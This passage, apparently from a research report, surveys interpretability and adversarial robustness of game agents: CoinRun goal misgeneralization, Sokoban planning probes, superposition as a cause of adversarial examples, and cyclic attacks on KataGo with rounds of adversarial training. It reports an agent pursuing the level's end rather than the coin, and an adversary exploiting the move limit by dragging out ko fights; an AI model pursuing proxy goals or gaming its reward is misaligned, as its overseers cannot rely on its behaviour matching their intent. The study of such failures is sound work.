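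This analysis did not predict one real weakness. Attribution correctly showed that seeing a coin raises the value estimate, which could easily suggest that the agent is trying to reach the coin. When other researchers later put the coin elsewhere, they found that a CoinRun agent is better described as heading for the end of the level. In training the coin was always at the end, so both goals led to the same behavior.

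### Sokoban: the plan inside the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied agents with the same design, a recurrent network that keeps an internal state from move to move and runs its three layers three times before each move. The agents have no separate search algorithm, so any planning has to happen inside the network.

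*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read such a plan. For each square, the probes predict which way the agent will next push a box off it and from which direction the agent will next step onto it. The plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent revises them when a route turns out to be blocked.

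To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. At the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way round in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. So the researchers could reliably make the agent play worse, but only by changing its activations, which someone designing a level can't do directly.

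A stress test produced a more natural failure. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their agent on 10-by-10 levels and adapted its output stage to handle larger boards. They then tested it on long zigzag corridors, which are easy for a person. The agent solved every zigzag up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how much extra time it had to compute before moving.

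The explanation came a year later, when Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the same network and found that 59 of them hold the plan. For example, a high activation in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time from each end. Walls produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. On large boards, the activations fade as the path gets longer, because training made the weights only as strong as small boards require. On one 40-by-40 level, the plan never got beyond 10 to 15 squares.

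This explanation led to a partial repair. Multiplying the weights that update the internal state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. It also let the agent solve another maze at sizes up to 40 by 40, when it had failed at 30 by 30 before the change. (The main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and describes a run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop.) On much larger levels the plan still faded. The researchers could have predicted the original failure if they had understood the channels first, but the stress test had already found it.

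Taufeeque and colleagues did make one real prediction, that the agent would choose a longer route over a shorter one if the longer route had a head start. The agent usually takes the shortest route, but according to the mechanism it never measures length and simply keeps whichever route connects first. They tested this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares by planting an internal state in which each route was two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

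The prediction correctly identifies a flaw in how the agent chooses. But the test used one level with a planted state. In ordinary play the agent plans both routes from scratch, so the shorter one usually connects first. The researchers can't explain some of the agent's more natural mistakes. For example, moving an obstacle or the agent by a single square can make the agent switch to a worse plan. If this were a two-player game, an opponent would look for irregularities of this kind.

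### Too many features for the space

The best-known failures of neural networks are adversarial examples, inputs with a tiny change that makes the network give a wrong answer. An image classifier might label a photo of a truck as a car after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

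On this view, each feature i is a direction vᵢ in the space of activations, and the activations are a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If the network uses 100, some must overlap. When it then reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and every direction has length 1. The second term is interference. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it add up. In an invented example, if 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, then raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 0.5.

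Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them on attacked inputs reduced their superposition.

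Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is less direct. Superposition can't be measured in it, so they trained a second network to describe ResNet18's activations using a few features at a time. This worked better on versions of ResNet18 that resist attacks, which suggests those versions have less superposition. Attacked images also activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. But they had no way to change the superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed too.

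Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. They trained networks to sort inputs into classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix of weights leading into that layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the true class and the attacker's target class, the best small change to the input is proportional to

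Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

They compared this with attacks that an ordinary search had found by following the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But in a network this simple, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, so the search was almost certain to find something similar.

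Two other results are more informative. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. Attacks transferred from one network to another 98% of the time when correlations in the data had forced both networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements differed.

In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in the final layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The squeeze also badly weakened the network, which had 59% accuracy on clean images, compared with 89% for the network with ten dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but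 not that it is always the cause.

This doesn't carry over easily to the attacks on KataGo. An attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly without changing what the picture shows, but a Go player can only add whole stones, and each one can change which groups live. The closest equivalent in Go is Lan and colleagues' method of adding meaningless stones, whereas the cyclic adversary has to play a long series of legal moves while KataGo replies.

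Superposition could still contribute to the blind spot. In the small networks, it increases as features become rarer. Large rings are very rare, so a network might store what little it learns about them in directions that overlap with those for more common shapes. But neither team tested a game-playing network, and Wu's double-counting explanation does not require superposition.

### When prediction worked, and what it cost

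Most of the successful predictions concerned a part of the network only a few steps from the output, or one whose activations had an obvious meaning. Leela Zero's flaw was in the policy head, and in Sokoban researchers could read the plan square by square. In the ladder study, where the calculation runs through dozens of layers, the researchers found an important channel but could not use it to make a prediction. The cyclic blind spot looks more like the ladder case, since the two channels that stood out in KataGo were at layer 26 and were probably not the root cause.

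The researchers could also choose the input freely, or even edit the network's internal state. None of these predictions had to work for an opponent in Go, who has to reach the bad position by playing against a program that searches.

A third condition, which may be the hardest to meet, is that people can read the network's features in the positions where it fails. When Hilton and colleagues trained their agent on only 100 levels, they could no longer make sense of most of its features. They suggest that a network develops readable features only where its training is varied enough, though they call this idea "highly unproven". If they are right, networks will be hardest to read in rare kinds of position, where blind spots are most likely.

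Computing power is not the obstacle. Patching each of Leela Zero's 10,240 layer-channel combinations on all 50 pairs of boards would take about 512,000 runs of the network. KataGo runs its own network about that many times in 125 moves at 4,096 visits per move, less than one long game. Training the cyclic adversary, by contrast, took 2,223 V100 GPU-days.

Predicting failures this way mainly requires expert time. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, compared with 47 million in Leela Zero's, and after several papers by two teams, nobody can yet explain some of its mistakes. Training an adversary also takes skilled people, who have to set up the curriculum and then study the games to see what went wrong, but they can start without a theory of how the network works.

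An adversary also produces something more useful, a series of games that the victim actually lost. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the concrete actions it makes possible and compare it with simpler methods. The Leela Zero prediction was specific and correct, but a simpler method, rotating boards at random, might have found the same flaw.

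Knowing a mechanism could still save researchers a lot of work if it helped them choose which kinds of position to test. If Wu had proposed his counting hypothesis before the attack, researchers would have known to test large rings, but only real games could have shown that an opponent can create them.

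## Repairing the agent by training it on its failures

The cyclic attack produced many games in which KataGo lost a ring of stones, and in December 2022 David Wu began training KataGo on positions from them. This is called adversarial training. Tseng's team later tried a more automatic version. Both repairs worked against the adversaries whose games were used in the training but failed against adversaries trained afterwards.

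### Three standards for a repair

Tseng and colleagues judge a repaired Go program in three ways, the first being whether it still makes game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid. In the formal version, an all-seeing observer picks moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as some beginners' habit of wasting moves to capture stones that are already dead. This can accidentally spoil an adversary's plan, but beginners stop doing it as they improve.

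The second standard is the cost of training a successful attacker. Let C(w) be the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins at least a fraction w of its games against the victim, using no more computing per move than the victim does. Nobody can calculate C(w) exactly, because that would mean trying every possible training method. But every successful attack puts a ceiling on it, and one ceiling is available for free:

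C(0.5) ≤ cost of training the victim

This holds because a program wins half its games against an identical copy. An attacker who could take the victim's weights would need no training, so the standard applies only to attackers who can run the network but can't copy it. A repair is impressive on this measure if attackers need a large share of the victim's training budget to beat it.

Third, a robust program should correct its mistakes when it has more time to search. The researchers measure how quickly the victim's win rate rises as it uses more visits, both against the adversary and against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs much more extra search to beat a weak adversary than to beat its copy, search isn't correcting the problem efficiently.

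All three standards concern the worst opponent in some class, so games against the old adversary can't show whether a program meets them. Suppose a hypothetical program misjudges 100 kinds of ring and an adversary exploits one. Training on that adversary's games could reduce the adversary's win rate from 97% to zero without fixing the other 99. An adaptive attack, trained after the repair, might find one of them.

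### Starting self-play from cyclic positions

In the first repair, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from a position in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides to the end, so if the value head had wrongly predicted that a ring of stones would survive, the result of the game would usually contradict it.

According to Wang and colleagues, Wu picked the positions by hand from their adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, which showed the same group with different numbers of liberties or of eyes that look false but are real. Without this contrast, a network trained only on doomed rings could learn that rings always die. Wu was openly unsure whether such a tiny share of games would have any effect.

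Training KataGo on its failures did have an effect, though it took months. Before the repair, the adversary had won all 50 of its games against a KataGo network that used 200 visits a move. It won 118 of 2,000 games against the network released in May 2023 when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Networks of several designs improved about equally for a given amount of training data.

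Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days (all GPU-days here are for V100 processors), it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40. It still captured rings, but now at the centre of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The adversary had become more specialised. Its win rate against the unrepaired 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. It remained a poor player overall. In FAR AI's published sample of games at 4,096 visits, it won by 84.5 to 112.5 points when it captured the ring and lost by 94.5 to 147.5 when it didn't.

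The repair did make KataGo harder to attack. Wang and colleagues stopped training their adversary because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising. They roughly estimated by extrapolation that an adversary might have needed about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of its games, several times the compute used for the original attack.

### Later networks and larger rings

Wu kept adding positions to the training as online players discovered other rings that KataGo misread. The share of self-play games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May network, measured by the data generated since the repair began.

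Tseng and colleagues attacked the December network by training the earlier adversary further against a succession of new KataGo releases. The resulting adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original one, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that the repair had closed off many variants of the attack, so that only a narrow one still worked reliably. (The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, also dates from this round.)

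In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. KataGo learned to handle these positions faster than it had the first set. Against the May 2024 network, the ring-capturing adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

The next cyclic adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of further training. It got KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training to save compute.

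The best earlier attack on the December network had won only 27% of its games at 65,536 visits, but the new adversary won 35% against that network without having trained on it. The December network was therefore more vulnerable than the first attack had shown, so the 27% does not show that it was harder to beat than the network with the most adversarial training. The results of adaptive attacks can greatly understate a weakness. The researchers think the earlier run had settled on a narrow shape that was hard to improve.

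Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand in 2023, learned both versions and tried them on the December network. Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to win with the narrow version at 512 visits, but won on the third attempt with the large ring at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the group inside the ring big, but not so big that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

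None of these networks meets the human standard. In the cyclic attacks, the adversary's group inside the ring has few liberties and no good way to defend itself, so an amateur playing KataGo's side could capture it before the ring was in danger.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repairs came months apart, and each responded to a few known attacks. Tseng and colleagues instead alternated attack and repair many times. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

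They also replaced the hand-picked positions with whole games. The victim played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so the games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the data. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less slowed the repair.

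In each round, the victim soon won over 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept its defences against the earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely reached 100%, even though an amateur could beat these adversaries. In the first round, its progress levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the team trained it for another 47 in the hope of a perfect record.

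Finding the next attack took far longer. The figures below are in GPU-days.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the victim | 61 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 282 |
| Training the adversary | 238 | 439 | 273 | 1,195 | 862 | 304 | 491 | 308 | 1,005 | 5,114 |

The ninth adversary never trained against more than 512 visits. It won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and still won 42% at 65,536, which is 128 times the most search it had trained against.

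The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims once those victims used 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary also beat all of those victims when they used deep search, so the weaker adversaries had probably got stuck on inferior versions of the attack, and their poor results were not good evidence that the repairs were working.

### Attackers who had not seen the earlier rounds

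The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final version.

One adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, but it still learned to capture a ring. It leaves many of its stones where KataGo could take them on the next move, and gets KataGo to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally secure because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can still connect through the other side. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints, and KataGo connects it by filling the ring's last liberty. Almost any other move would have been better, including any of the available captures.

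This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the fully trained cyclic adversary and took just 211 more GPU-days to train. It begins by passing several times, and it won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Iterated training may therefore have made the victim more resistant to new adversaries when it searches deeply. But deep search still does not reliably protect it, because the ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Stalled training runs are also weak evidence of resistance, since the original cyclic adversary stalled too before it learned to beat deep search.

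The repair also made the program slightly weaker, though it remains far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a difference of about 107 Elo points.

### The price of each attack

The table lists each repair beside the attacks that followed it. Compute figures are in GPU-days and come from Tseng and colleagues, who estimate that training the 2022 network took 21,681. Wang and colleagues had earlier estimated less, so the compute used to train the original adversary is 10% of the network's here instead of 14%.

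| Victim | Training since the repair began | New attack | Training added for the attack | Attack's total cost as a share of the victim's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at other depths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 network, unrepaired | None | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 network | 2,789 | Cyclic, at the side | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
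| December 2023 network | 10,383 | Cyclic, narrow | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 network | 10,383 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | – | 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 network | 18,412 | Cyclic, large ring | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round victim | 282 | Ninth adversary | 1,005 | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round victim | 282 | Cyclic, bamboo joints | 1,237 | 5% | 4% | 81% at 512 |
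| Nine-round victim | 282 | Cyclic, opening passes | 211 | 9% | 5% | 91% at 512 |

The total compute for an attack includes the training of the earlier adversaries it was built from. Anyone who already has one of those adversaries needs only the added training, which for the large ring attack took under 1% of the compute used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. The total for the nine-round victim likewise includes the compute for the adversaries it trained against, since the defenders had to train those too.

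For the official KataGo networks, the second column greatly overstates the compute used for the repair, because nearly all of that training was ordinary self-play. If games from cyclic positions took about as much compute as other games, the repair used 0.08% of the 2,789 GPU-days, or roughly 2 GPU-days. The attack that defeated this repair took 1,155 GPU-days. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the repairs.

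So repairing a known failure takes very little effort, but finding the next one takes a lot. This is a problem for defenders, who have to find a failure before they can repair it. They need to find as many as they can, whereas an attacker needs only one.

GPU-days also leave out people's time, and attacks like the gift adversary's still need expert supervision. During training, this adversary began dragging out games with ko fights until they reached the move limit. At one point, this happened in 59% of games. The team had to count such games as losses and then penalise them more heavily before the adversary stopped.

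By the search standard, every repair falls short against the strongest adversaries. Tseng and colleagues found that the victims need more extra search to beat these adversaries than to beat a fixed copy of themselves. Increasing the May 2024 network's search sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, raised its win rate against the large-ring adversary from 25% to 44%. Search helped much more against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks.

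### Did understanding the failure help?

Wu's repair relied more on human understanding than the nine-round procedure did. Wu knew that rings were the problem and chose examples accordingly, varying liberties and false-looking eyes, the features Wu also uses to explain the error. The nine-round procedure used no such knowledge. Its victim learned from playing the adversary, and the same code would have run unchanged if the weakness had been unrelated to rings.

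If understanding made a large difference, Wu's repair should have needed fewer examples or protected KataGo against more kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues do say that playing whole games uses data less efficiently than starting from chosen positions. This is plausible, since a game may last more than a hundred moves before a ring forms.

A crude calculation shows no large saving in compute, though. KataGo had used about 2 GPU-days on games from cyclic positions by May 2023, when it could reliably beat the original adversary. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim's progress levelled off after 14 GPU-days, about 2.5 of which (18%) were used on games against that adversary. The two amounts are similar but hard to compare, because the networks differed in size, the tests used different amounts of search, and KataGo may have been able to beat the adversary well before May.

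Wu's repair looks better when the program uses little or no search. Without any search, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94% of games, while the nine-round victims kept losing a significant share of games to their latest adversary even at 16 visits. But the May 2023 network also had more layers and far more ordinary training.

Other results suggest the opposite. The ninth adversary, trained against the automatic repair, won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The narrow cyclic adversary, trained against the December network, won only 5% of its games against the nine-round victim. This could mean that automatic repair protects against more kinds of ring, but it could equally mean that the narrow adversary had learned a trick that worked on one family of networks.

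The two repairs differ in so many ways that the published results can't show whether Wu's insight helped. A fair test, which neither team ran, would start several copies of the same network and give each the same amount of training. One copy would train on contrasting pairs of rings, another on the same number of positions drawn at random from the adversary's wins, and a third would play whole games. Each would then face several adaptive attacks with equal budgets, since a single attack can get stuck.

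Human understanding clearly saved effort in finding new failures. Once Go players knew what to look for, they could find more rings that KataGo misjudged, without training an adversary, and Wu could add them to the training data. In the nine-round experiment, each new variant took an average of 568 GPU-days.

All of this understanding came from watching games and testing positions. Neither repair used the channels that stood out at layer 26, so the results of adversarial training provide no evidence for or against repair by interpretability.

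### Why each repair covers so little

Wu says new cyclic attacks keep appearing because there are enormously many kinds of cyclic fight. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside it may be dead, alive or unsettled, and the ring may be racing to capture it, racing against a group outside, or trying to make eyes. Fights also differ in their kos, in the liberties of each group, and in whether there is a second ring inside the first.

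The number of kinds grows quickly, even with coarse categories. Suppose there are three sizes of ring, three types of eye and three states of the inner group, and that loose connections, kos and an outside race can each be present or absent. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 kinds. If the ring and its opponent can each have between one and ten liberties, there are 21,600.

Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and KataGo handles them very well. Wu says this is because self-play explores those races thoroughly, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. A person who understands why a ring can die doesn't need to see each of the 21,600 cases. In the interview published by Go Magic, Wu says that people often grasp the key concept after a few examples, but networks seem to need examples across very many variations.

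An adversary supplies few of those variations. Once it finds one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, it can keep winning with that kind, so its training does little to push it towards others. KataGo then trains on thousands of examples of much the same fight. After nine rounds it had trained against nine adversaries, each of which mostly used one kind of ring, and the last attack succeeded with a different kind.

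This also bears on whether retraining fixes the faulty calculation or only adds corrections to it. If Wu's counting hypothesis is right, a fixed count should work for large rings as well as small ones, so the May 2024 network's losses to the large-ring adversary suggest that it had mostly learned corrections. This is an inference from the network's play, but a researcher could test it by comparing the activations of the original and retrained networks on a ring size that neither had trained on, to see whether the retrained one still goes wrong at the same layer.

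### Training against many opponents at once

A natural response is to train the program against a varied population of opponents instead of one adversary at a time. Policy-space response oracles are one family of methods for doing this. The trainer keeps a growing collection of strategies, works out a mixture of them that is hard to beat, trains a new strategy against that mixture, and adds it to the collection. DeepMind used a related method for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, training a league of agents in which some learned to expose the weaknesses of others.

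Wang and colleagues think such methods may produce more robust programs than self-play, but would need more computing power. Tseng and colleagues suggest the methods could automatically find strategies such as the cyclic attack and remove the program's weakness to them through training. Neither team tried these methods on KataGo.

A population of adversaries helps only if its members differ. The nine adversaries each descended from the previous one, and all of them captured rings. The bamboo-joint adversary started from a point before the discovery of rings but ended up capturing them as well. The gift adversary shared that starting point but trained against a different network and found a different type of weakness. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that varying the starting point alone may not be enough.

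The other difficulty is the amount of compute needed. At 568 GPU-days each, 100 distinct attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the whole training of the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways of generating attacks that use less compute. One proposal is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the network's activations directly and the network learns to give good answers anyway. This removes the need for an adversary to find legal moves that lead to a bad position. But some of these changes may not correspond to anything that could happen on a board, so the network might spend its training on errors it would never make.

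If researchers knew which activations carry the faulty judgement of rings, they could focus the retraining on those activations. This is only a possibility so far, because the study of KataGo's channels didn't establish which ones cause the error.

### The weakness in current versions of KataGo

In an interview Go Magic published on 23 March 2026, Wu describes the weakness to cyclic attacks as reduced but not solved, and says that "no one really knows" how to make networks reliable in such positions. The conversation may be older than its publication date, because the interviewer says the research on these attacks came out "a year or two ago", and the first version appeared in November 2022.

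The May 2024 network is the latest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and results against it may not hold for its successors. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng's team left out because running them would have required substantial changes to its attack software. The newer networks have probably been trained on more kinds of ring. Based on results so far, they should beat the published adversaries easily, but an adversary trained specifically against them would very likely find a weakness.

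## Repairing the agent by changing its design

Developers can retrain KataGo on games it lost without knowing why it lost them. If they have a theory of the cause, they can change the program itself, for example by forbidding a bad move or replacing the type of network that makes the mistake. This also tests the theory, because the repair should fail if the theory is wrong.

### The rule against early passing

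KataGo lost to its first adversary because it passed while the result could still change, so Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that lets it pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent couldn't capture it even by playing any number of moves in a row, and pass-alive territory is roughly the area that such groups enclose. KataGo's code already included an algorithm, published in 1976, that finds these groups quickly.

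The rule leaves the network unchanged and sets the probability of a forbidden pass to zero after the search. Wang and colleagues also had to stop KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory. When KataGo can't pass, it has to place a stone somewhere, and it might otherwise have filled its own liberties until it lost the territory.

With the rule in place, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. KataGo with the rule won 46% of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither searched, and 46% again when both used 2,048 visits per move.

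But the rule also created a new weakness. In a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one of them first loses stones. Both players should therefore leave the position alone, which means passing at the end of the game. Wang and colleagues show a board on which KataGo without the rule, at 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the rule, KataGo has to play, fills a shared liberty, and loses by 25.5. The team discovered this when they trained another adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint. The adversary consistently set up such sekis, and it lost when KataGo played without the rule.

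The diagnosis was correct, and it came entirely from watching games. The rule was possible because there is an exact test for when passing is safe, and it is quick enough to run at every move. An exception for sekis would need a similar test for them, which is harder to write.

### Ladders, liberties and rings

KataGo's developers also used ordinary code to supply facts that networks often get wrong. Many Go programs misread ladders, even with thousands of search visits per move. A ladder can last for dozens of moves, but at each step the defender has only one way to try to escape and the attacker has only one way to continue. The code can therefore play out the whole sequence, and KataGo receives the result as part of its input.

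Liberties are even easier to compute, because code can go through a group stone by stone, mark each stone and liberty it has seen, and count each liberty once. David Wu suspects that the network fails to keep track of what it has already counted when a group forms a ring. Wang and colleagues report that programs sometimes overlooked that a very large group was about to be captured, and that including liberty counts in KataGo's input reduced this problem. But the counts did not prevent the cyclic attack, because judging a fight takes more than knowing how many liberties each group has.

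A similar repair for cyclic groups would need code that detects a ring and predicts whether it will live. A short program could detect the ring by removing a group's stones from the board and checking whether the remaining points fall into separate regions. But whether the ring lives depends on who wins the fight around it. Both sides usually have many sensible moves in such a fight, so code can't simply play it out like a ladder.

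The algorithm for pass-alive groups works on rings. For instance, it correctly recognises a two-headed dragon with two one-point eyes. But it certifies only groups that would survive even if their owner made no further moves. Most living groups don't meet that standard until late in the game, so a ring that fails the test may still be safe.

A more modest change would be to add an input that marks closed loops and let the network learn how to use it. No one seems to have published an attempt at this. It would help if the network's main difficulty is telling a loop from a line, but the network would still have to learn from very few examples how a loop changes a fight. In the forum thread where Wu posted as lightvector, another member suggested also training KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board join and loops are more common. That would provide more examples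 of loops, but the board would have no corners or edges, so many ordinary groups would live or die differently than in standard Go.

All these measures require someone to know about the weakness in advance. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the ladder code, and add that even known flaws may sometimes be too difficult to fix with hand-written code.

### The case against convolutions

KataGo and the five other programs that first lost to cyclic attacks all use convolutional networks, as far as anyone can tell (Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source). Convolution is therefore an obvious possible cause, and it could produce the problem in two ways.

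A convolutional network with few layers can't connect distant parts of a large group, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specialised networks for download, warns that a network with only six blocks has too few layers to combine information from the whole board, and may be unusually weak in situations with very large groups or capturing races. If each block has two convolutional layers, information travels about 12 points through six blocks, and the board is 19 points wide. But the network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain its mistakes.

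The other possibility is Wu's double counting, which extra layers would make worse, because they allow more laps of the ring.

Either way, a network that doesn't pass information from neighbour to neighbour might avoid the mistake. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every point on the board can draw on every other point within a single layer. The basic operation, called attention, computes for each point i

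new value at i = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the sum runs over all 361 points of the board and vⱼ is a set of numbers computed from the activations at point j. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on how well the activations at the two points match. In principle, a transformer could collect information from all of a group's liberties in one step, counting each of them once. FAR AI's article *Beyond the Board* gives a simpler version of this argument, that a convolutional network may struggle with a ring larger than its local field of view, while a transformer processes the whole board together.

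This argument is incomplete, because the network has to work out which stones belong to a group before it can collect the group's liberties. To do that, it has to follow the connections from stone to stone. A transformer also has to learn a procedure for this, and that procedure could fail on loops too.

### A transformer that still loses its rings

Tseng and colleagues tested the convolution hypothesis by training a 16-layer transformer with a method similar to KataGo's, using only games it played against itself. Training took 563 GPU-days, less than 4% of the compute used to train KataGo's 2022 network. The transformer was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but they estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move.

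FAR AI's page *Vision transformer* describes three games against professionals, in which the transformer used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. It lost the first game to Li after misplaying the flying dagger, the complicated opening that KataGo's developers had added to KataGo's training by hand. The transformer's training data didn't include that opening's variations. Li agreed to avoid it in the second game, and the transformer won by four points.

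Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and has built a group there by move 49. The transformer surrounds the group, completes its own ring at move 248, and captures the group at move 255. The adversary then plays back into the space and builds another group, and by move 283 the transformer can no longer save its ring.

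Kellin Pelrine also used a cyclic attack to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudges rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

*Vision transformer* concludes that convolution is not the root cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutions, so replacing them with attention isn't enough to remove it. Convolutions may still contribute to KataGo's own mistakes, because two networks can fail on the same positions for different reasons. One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board*, who had earlier suspected convolutions, conceded the point but noted that the attack on the transformer looks clearly different. Against the transformer, the adversary tends to build small groups inside the ring and to fill the board until little open space remains. Different causes would also be consistent with the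 view of Wu (lightvector), who wrote that such networks learn "one wrong algorithm or another" for judging groups.

The transformer also had far less training than KataGo, so it may have encountered very few rings. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem, but they think it more likely comes from self-play. In self-play, the program only faces an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does, so it has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

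### A hybrid that does better

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) combines the two designs in a network called ResTNet. It places transformer blocks between convolutional ones, so that the convolutional blocks detect local shapes while the transformer blocks connect distant parts of the board.

The first experiment compared six-block networks on a 9-by-9 board by playing them against four small KataGo networks. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and the pure transformer won 39.9%. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, repeated once, won 60.8%. The three worst networks each had at least four transformer blocks in a row, so the local processing done by convolutional blocks matters in Go.

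For the full-sized board, Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was entirely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. They took 24 positions from the cyclic adversary's published games, each already containing a ring, and had each network play the adversary 30 times from each position. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of its games against the convolutional network but only 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet did better from all 24 positions, though the adversary's success rate against it varied from 0% to 50% depending on the position.

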